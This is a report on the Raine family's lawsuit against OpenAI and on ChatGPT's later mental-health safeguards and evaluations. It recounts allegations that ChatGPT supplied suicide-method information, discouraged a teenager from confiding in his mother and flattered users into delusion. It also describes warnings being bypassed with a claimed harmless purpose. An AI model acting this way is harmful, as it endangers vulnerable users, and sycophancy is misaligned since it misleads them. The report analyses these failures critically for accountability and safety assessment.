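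OpenAI published the *Model Spec* (2024), the first version of its document on model behaviour, on 8 May, five days before GPT-4o came out. It told the model to give people with mental health problems space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources. It also said the model "should not change or quit the conversation". The Raines say this instruction replaced the old refusals. But the same document contains a firm rule that the model "must not encourage or enable self-harm", illustrated by a refusal to give information about methods. Staying in the conversation was a default, which ranked below that rule. The 2024 text was clearer about method information than the 2022 guidelines, whose entry on self-harm did not mention it.

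OpenAI also wrote that it had not yet used the Model Spec in that form, although parts of it came from guidance already used in training. The document is very unlikely to have reshaped the model the company launched five days later.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (12 February 2025) went further and told the model to "never change or quit the conversation" when a user raised mental health. The Raines stress that it moved self-harm from the heading for disallowed content to one about taking extra care, where they say the model only had to "try" to prevent harm. But the ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm kept the same wording, and neither developers nor users could override it. The word "try" comes from a neighbouring passage about dangers such as gas leaks.

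The Raines also argue that the rules forbade the model to ask what a user intended. That prohibition appears in the February 2025 text, in a passage on illegal behaviour. Under the May 2024 text, the model was supposed to ask when a request was unclear.

These documents do not show that OpenAI dropped its ban on helping with self-harm. If the chat logs are as the Raines describe, ChatGPT broke the written rules, which suggests negligence or a defective design more than a deliberate policy. The Raines also note that Adam's use rose sharply after February 2025, but his use had been growing since the autumn and his distress was deepening.

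The plaintiffs' better argument is that OpenAI told the model to stay in the kind of long conversation where its safeguards weaken. They cite OpenAI's own tests, in which GPT-4o passed 100% of those with a single request for self-harm instructions but 73.5% of those with several turns. The longer tests may also have been harder in other ways, but a failure rate of about one in four is high for a safeguard against suicide.

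A chatbot still has good reason not to abandon a person who discloses suicidal thoughts. That person may have told nobody else, and a flat refusal could feel like rejection and discourage them from confiding in anyone again. The chatbot can keep listening while refusing to give information about suicide methods and urging the person to contact someone who can help. It is unclear whether it can do this reliably for months.

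The amended complaint cites a September 2025 open letter from clinicians. They recommended that at the first sign of suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT should say that it is not human and cannot provide the support the user needs, and direct the user to someone they trust or to 988. That is more cautious than OpenAI's approach, but quite different from the bare "I can't answer that" of 2022, which the Raines want OpenAI to restore.

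### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, and said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

That number is compatible with the Raines' figures. Their original complaint accepts that ChatGPT sometimes gave crisis resources and answered a series of explicit messages with gentle suggestions to seek help. The amended complaint adds that it often gave no warning at all. If there were 100 referrals, each answering a different flagged message, 277 of the 377 flagged messages would have received none. Some of these may have been false alarms, since 196 of the flags had a confidence of 50% or less. A referral also does not cancel out information about suicide methods given in the same conversation.

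OpenAI also says that Adam had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT. The Raines' own complaint quotes him writing that he had been suicidal since about age 11. ChatGPT therefore did not start his suicidal thoughts, but it could still have made them more dangerous, as his parents allege.

According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), OpenAI points out that Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life. This fits the Raines' account, in which he tried to get his mother to notice an injury and ChatGPT later advised him not to confide in her. OpenAI also argues that he had other sources of information about suicide. If so, the information ChatGPT gave him about methods may have made less difference, but that argument does not address the allegation that ChatGPT discouraged him from getting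 help.

Newser's *OpenAI Blames Teen's 'Misuse' of ChatGPT for His Suicide* summarises two further defences, the first being that Adam got around ChatGPT's warnings. According to the complaint, he did this by claiming a harmless purpose that ChatGPT had already suggested to him. The warnings were a poor safeguard if a 16-year-old could remove them with one sentence.

OpenAI also argues that Adam broke its terms of use, which require parental consent for users under 18 and forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm. The Raines reply that OpenAI did not verify ages, and that ChatGPT's memory had recorded that he was 16. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT the way it was built to work.

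OpenAI has said that the quoted chats "require more context", which it gave the court under seal, according to *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*. The Raines' two complaints lend this some support, because the amended one quotes more of ChatGPT's last reply than the original did, including a request that Adam talk to it before doing anything final. The Raines present this request as another attempt to keep him engaged, but it could also be an attempt to delay him. The full logs should help a jury decide how typical the worst replies were.

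### The open legal questions

The strict liability claims depend on whether ChatGPT is a product. Strict liability developed around physical goods and generally does not cover services. Software that writes a new reply to every message has features of both. If the court decides ChatGPT is a service, the negligence claims could still go ahead.

To prove causation, the Raines must show that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in Adam's death, but not that it was the only one. Courts have often treated suicide as an independent act that relieves the defendant of responsibility, but they make exceptions, for instance where the defendant had a duty to protect the person. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make causation harder to prove, though a victim's vulnerability does not excuse a defendant who makes matters worse.

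OpenAI also invokes Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law that protects online services from liability as publishers of information that someone else provides. This defence suits a chatbot less well than a forum that hosts users' posts, because no other person wrote the replies Adam received. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT's replies derive from other people's writing and from the user's messages.

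The constitutional protection of free speech is a stronger obstacle, although an early ruling went against a chatbot company. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the case to proceed. She declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She also let the product claims proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. Her ruling does not bind a California court, and in January 2026 the parties agreed to settle.

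Conway's distinction would split the Raines' case. ChatGPT's memory, its lack of age checks and its failure to stop a conversation are matters of design. What it wrote about Adam's family is harder to separate from the ideas it expressed. Information about suicide methods may be the easiest content for the Raines to challenge, even if a court treats the replies as speech. In 2014 Minnesota's Supreme Court held that the state could punish people for assisting a suicide, including through words, but not for merely encouraging or advising it.

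Altman is not personally liable just because he runs the company. The Raines must show that he took part in the wrongdoing. They allege that he brought GPT-4o's launch forward to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, and overruled staff who wanted more time for safety tests, cutting months of planned testing to a week. Even if this is true, the Raines must connect it to Adam's death. They say the team that assessed catastrophic risks was rushed, but a longer review by that team might not have improved ChatGPT's replies to suicidal users.

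### The coordinated proceeding and the newer lawsuits

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy put 12 cases, including Raine's and Brooks's, into a coordinated proceeding, a California procedure that places similar lawsuits before one judge (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). The proceeding is JCCP No. 5431, ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and another plaintiff, First County Bank, opposed it. The Raines had the oldest case and may have feared delay. The order paused all 12 cases until a coordination trial judge was appointed, and it set no trial date. As of early December 2026, there still appears to be no trial date and no published ruling on whether OpenAI is liable.

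More cases are likely to join. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists four new private suits filed in San Francisco on 14 October. One of that month's suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy organisation that represents many of the plaintiffs. Some plaintiffs allege both delusions and self-harm. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

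Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. The eight states mainly accuse the company of presenting its products as safe when they were harmful, particularly to children. A state can generally prove deception without proving that a product caused a particular death, so these suits may avoid the question of causation, which is the hardest in the Raines' case. The eight October suits share lawyers and, as Bernard and Hendrix note, large identical passages, so they are closer to a single argument than to eight independent judgements of the evidence.

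## What OpenAI changed in ChatGPT and whether it works

OpenAI released the first of its changes on 4 August 2025, three weeks before the Raines sued. ChatGPT began showing a pop-up during long sessions that asked whether it was a good time for a break. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the OpenAI post that introduced the pop-up, conceded that GPT-4o had at times failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

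OpenAI first outlined most of the later measures in two other posts. On 26 August, the day the Raines sued, it promised parental controls and an update to GPT-5, which had just replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model. It was also considering whether ChatGPT should alert a person the user had chosen. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, set out a 120-day programme and added a plan to pass conversations with distressed users to a different kind of model.

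| Measure | First announced | Released | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break reminders | 4 August 2025 | 4 August 2025 | Still in use |
| Routing to reasoning models | 2 September 2025 | Late September 2025 | Ended for free and Go accounts in December 2025 |
| Parental controls | 26 August 2025 | 29 September 2025 | More kinds of alert from July 2026 |
| Retrained GPT-5 | 26 August 2025 | 3 October 2025 | Newer models have replaced it |
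| Age prediction | 16 September 2025 | From 20 January 2026 | Feeds ChatGPT for Teens, launched 18 August 2026 |
| Retirement of GPT-4o | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | Developers kept access |
| Trusted Contact | 26 August 2025, as an idea | From 7 May 2026 | Still offered |
| Safety summaries | 26 August 2025, as research | By 14 May 2026 | Cover only self-harm and harm to others |

OpenAI released parental controls on time, but Trusted Contact came four months after the 120 days ended. Another idea from August, a network of licensed therapists whom users could reach through ChatGPT, was missing from the safeguards OpenAI listed in May 2026.

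California law now requires some of these measures. Since January 2026, Senate Bill 243 has required operators of "companion chatbots", which arguably include ChatGPT, to have a protocol for users with suicidal thoughts and to remind users they know are minors to take breaks.

### Parental controls and age prediction

To use the parental controls, a parent and a teenager link their ChatGPT accounts. Either can send the invitation, which the other must accept. The parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off features such as voice, image generation and memory. But the default settings listed in OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* leave most features on and set no quiet hours. A parent who links the accounts and changes nothing mainly gets safety alerts and a filter on content such as violent or romantic roleplay.

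An alert about self-harm begins when OpenAI's software flags a conversation. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, says in Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen* that full-time employees review all flagged content before the company notifies a parent, which it aims to do within an hour. In July 2026 OpenAI began alerting parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity, according to an update to OpenAI's *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish edition of its original announcement. In August it added alerts about eating disorders. The parent learns the type of concern and may get advice on finding support, but sees none of the conversation.

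OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) says that some alerts will be false alarms, but that a needless alert is better than silence. The company also tells parents that the alerts are not real-time monitoring and may miss a danger. No trigger covers delusions, so a teenager who wrongly believed they had made a major discovery, as Allan Brooks did, would set off an alert only if the conversation also turned to one of the listed dangers.

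A teenager can avoid the parental controls by declining a parent's invitation to link accounts. The teenager can also unlink the accounts later, which ends the alerts but sends the parent a notice. The controls cover only the linked account, so a second account would avoid them too. They also depend on a parent thinking to set them up, and the Raines say they learned what their son had been telling ChatGPT only after his death.

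Age prediction covers some teenagers whose parents never link accounts. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes software that estimates whether a user is under 18 from the age they gave, how long the account has existed, and when and how they use it. If the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the restrictions for teenagers. Adults can remove them by submitting a selfie or, depending on the country, an identity document. An outside company, Persona, checks these and deletes them within seven days, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*.

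OpenAI did not say in its January announcement how often the software misjudges users' ages. User complaints will not reveal this either, because a 16-year-old whom the software mistakes for an adult has no reason to complain, unlike an adult who loses features.

The released system is also narrower than the one OpenAI first described. Altman (2025) wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the user's parents, or the authorities if it could not reach the parents and harm was imminent. In the released system, alerts go only to parents with linked accounts, and the software that estimates a user's age cannot identify the user's parents.

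### Trusted Contact and safety summaries

Trusted Contact offers adult users a similar alert. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that a user can name one other adult, who has a week to accept. If OpenAI's software later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Human reviewers then decide whether to send the contact a brief message, which mentions self-harm but includes no chat details. OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour.

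Users can choose the contact while they are well, which is a strength of the design. But many people who later need the feature will not have set it up, and those who have can remove the contact even during a crisis.

Safety summaries are meant to help ChatGPT recognize when a request that looks harmless in a new chat may be risky because the user wrote about self-harm in an earlier one. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes about such warning signs. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

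Like Trusted Contact, the summaries do not cover delusions. They carry warnings from one chat to the next only for signs of suicide, self-harm or violence, even though ordinary memory can carry a delusional story across chats. A user like Brooks has to rely mainly on break reminders and the model's training.

### What ChatGPT does when a user is in crisis

OpenAI said in September 2025 that its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, followed safety rules more consistently. Late that month, ChatGPT began switching models in the middle of sensitive conversations, TechRadar reported in *ChatGPT is getting parental controls starting today*. The switch was not always to a reasoning model. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) says that users who had selected a non-reasoning model would go to GPT-5 Instant, a fast chat model, so that help came sooner.

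On 11 December 2025, OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning models for free users and subscribers to its cheaper Go plan. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* presents this as a way to save money. According to Storyboard18, OpenAI responded that GPT-5.2 Instant had improved enough to handle sensitive conversations.

Some later evidence suggests that the loss may be small. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested a later model, GPT-5.4, on real users' conversations. Setting it to reason at length reduced delusion-linked replies by only 2.6 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. In the same study, the Chinese model Qwen reasoned that it should not claim to be sentient but that "within the narrative" it was alive through the user's love. Longer reasoning gives a model more room both to apply its rules and to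 find exceptions to them. The study did not compare the models that OpenAI switched between in 2025, so it does not show whether ending the switch was safe.

In its 3 October 2025 update to GPT-5, OpenAI trained the model to avoid affirming unfounded beliefs, notice indirect signs of suicide risk and encourage relationships with other people. In the company's example, a user writes that planes are targeting them and stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT acknowledges the fear but says that "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts". It then suggests calming exercises and recommends talking to a friend, a doctor or the 988 line.

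ChatGPT never replied this directly when Brooks asked whether he was delusional. But even this hand-picked example keeps some of the old flattery. It tells the user that feeling targeted means "You're paying very close attention", which compliments a perception that is probably a symptom.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to respond with empathy when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, to withhold information about methods, and to direct the user to a crisis line or someone they trust. Under the company's general approach, which it calls "safe completion," the model refuses the dangerous part of a request and helps with the rest where it can do so safely.

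### OpenAI's test results

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI published three kinds of results for the retrained model. An automated test, with more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area, compared it with the 15 August version of GPT-5. Clinicians compared its replies with GPT-4o's. OpenAI also estimated how much less often ChatGPT broke the company's guidelines in actual use.

| Area | Compliant replies in automated test, August to October | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, according to clinicians | Estimated fall in non-compliant replies in actual use |
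|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 27% to 92% | 39% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% to 91% | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 97% | 42% | About 80% |

All three suggest that the model improved, but by different amounts. In the automated test for psychosis and mania, non-compliant replies fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. The clinicians found only a 39% reduction, even though they compared the new model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already described as worse than GPT-5 in mental health emergencies. The clinicians may have rated different conversations, but their smaller figure is a reason to be cautious about the automated test's rise in compliance from 27% to 92%.

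The choice of test cases probably exaggerated that jump. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases its existing models handled badly, so a new model could hardly do worse on them.

*DelusionEval* shows how large this effect might be. Moore and colleagues selected conversations in which chatbots, mostly GPT-4o, had behaved badly, then had GPT-4o write new replies to the same messages. The share of delusion-linked replies fell from 86% to 50%, though nobody had retrained the model. The researchers expected a fall because they had picked the worst conversations, but said the absence of features such as memory may also have contributed.

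Another language model graded OpenAI's automated tests, so "92% compliant" means this grader found 92% of replies acceptable under OpenAI's own rules. The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. OpenAI also did not say how many replies the clinicians judged undesired, so a 39% reduction could mean a fall from 50% to about 30%, or from 10% to about 6%.

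These scores measure how often the model's replies followed OpenAI's policy, not how often users were harmed. OpenAI chose hard cases, so it warns that the failure rates are higher than in ordinary use. A compliant reply may also fail to help the person who reads it, and the tests did not follow anyone to check. The scores are more useful for showing where the model still fails. When test users asked for self-harm instructions, the share of replies that stayed within policy rose from 80.5% to 89%, so about one reply in nine still broke it.

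In May 2026 OpenAI reported that safety summaries had improved safe replies across separate conversations by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. It tested them on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. Within a single long conversation, its updates improved safe replies by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. The company gave no starting scores, but simple arithmetic limits what they can have been. If safe replies became 39% more common and cannot exceed 100%, they made up at most

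$$\frac{100\%}{1.39}\approx 72\%$$

of replies before. The same calculation gives at most 66% for harm to others, and at most 67% for suicide and self-harm in long conversations. If OpenAI meant percentage points, the starting scores were lower still.

Yet in October 2025 OpenAI had estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations about self-harm and suicide. Both results can be true because the company used different tests, but the October figure alone would have made the problem look nearly solved.

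OpenAI also scored the summaries, which averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. So some notes about a user's state of mind presumably contain mistakes.

OpenAI has added its mental health and emotional reliance tests to the checks it runs before releasing a model, but outsiders still cannot judge the tests properly. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, complained that OpenAI gives "vanishingly little detail" about what the tests cover. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who analysed Brooks's transcript, has called on the company to prove its claims of improvement.

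### Independent tests

Some of the evidence comes from outside OpenAI. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, a team led from Princeton had research assistants copy a simulated user's messages into the ordinary ChatGPT website and grade the replies. The paper reports that GPT-4o scored three times as high as GPT-5 for harmful behaviours such as reinforcing delusions. GPT-5 still flattered the user about once per reply and seldom pushed back.

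The two models referred users to outside help about equally often, but at different times. GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth reply and then declined, while GPT-5's increased towards the end of the 20-reply conversation, when the simulated user was likely to be further into a delusion. But when one simulated user claimed to be in an ambulance and then at the hospital, GPT-5 carried on chatting as if this were plausible.

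The team also compared its results from the developers' version of GPT-5 with another researcher's results from August. In August, harmful behaviours outnumbered protective ones by about ten to one. By early October the ratio had roughly reversed under the same model name. The retraining of 3 October is a likely explanation. If so, the comparison is good independent evidence that the retraining had a large effect, but it also shows how quickly a test result can go out of date.

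The study is small, with 14 conversations for each version of each model, and its human graders agreed only moderately. *DelusionEval* is larger and uses real chats instead of simulated users. Moore and colleagues took 589 excerpts from the chats of 18 people who had reported psychological harm. They gave each model the conversation up to one of the user's messages and had it write the next reply. Another language model then checked the reply for 16 behaviours.

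GPT-5.4 gave delusion-linked replies 15.6% of the time, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o on the same conversations. Replies that facilitated violence or self-harm fell from 6.7% to below 1%. GPT-5.2 also did better than GPT-4o in the test from City University of New York and King's College London. But GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, which gave delusion-linked replies 32.3% of the time, so a newer model isn't necessarily safer.

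Long conversations remained a problem. When a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, 30% of replies failed to discourage self-harm. This rose to 41.1% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages. OpenAI had publicly acknowledged this kind of weakness a year before.

*DelusionEval* could be too harsh on the newer models, because each excerpt already contains another chatbot's bad replies, which a new model might never have written. It could also be too lenient, since the models had no memory of other chats. A grant from OpenAI helped fund the study, but it criticises every developer's models, including OpenAI's, so the money is unlikely to have bought a favourable result.

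### Privacy, refusal and warmth

Altman argues that conversations with an AI deserve the kind of legal protection given to conversations with doctors and lawyers. In August 2025 OpenAI said that, to protect privacy, it did not refer self-harm cases to the police. For teenagers, Altman puts safety ahead of privacy. The Raines want OpenAI to go further and tell parents whenever a child expresses suicidal thoughts. An alert might bring help in time, but a teenager who expects one may stop confiding in anything that could send it, and some teenagers' parents are part of the danger. Sending a short notice without a transcript is a reasonable compromise if reviewers pick the right cases, but OpenAI has not published how often they do.

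OpenAI's policy is still for ChatGPT to stay in the conversation but refuse to give dangerous information. The *DelusionEval* result is a problem for this policy, because a model that discourages self-harm less often as a chat grows becomes less safe the longer the conversation continues.

Altman wrote that ChatGPT should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide, but should not discuss suicide with a teenager even for creative writing. The adult rule avoids refusing novelists needlessly, but it also applies to any teenager whom the age software misclassifies as an adult. The Raines allege that their son got past ChatGPT's warnings by claiming a harmless purpose.

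OpenAI has had the most trouble removing ChatGPT's warmth. When the company removed GPT-4o in August 2025, users protested so strongly that it restored the model for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). OpenAI (2026) said when it announced the model's final retirement that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates the model's appeal if it includes the many free users who could not choose it.

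Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) found that training language models to be warmer also made them more sycophantic and less reliable. Still, people who liked GPT-4o's manner had a fair point, since a cold reply can put off someone who is lonely or frightened. Josh Golin of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, told Engadget that memory is another major cause of attachment, and ChatGPT leaves it on by default for teenagers in most places.

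OpenAI made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more personable in response to users who liked GPT-4o, and it lets users choose a friendlier style. It has been stricter for teenagers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the chatbot should not use romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.
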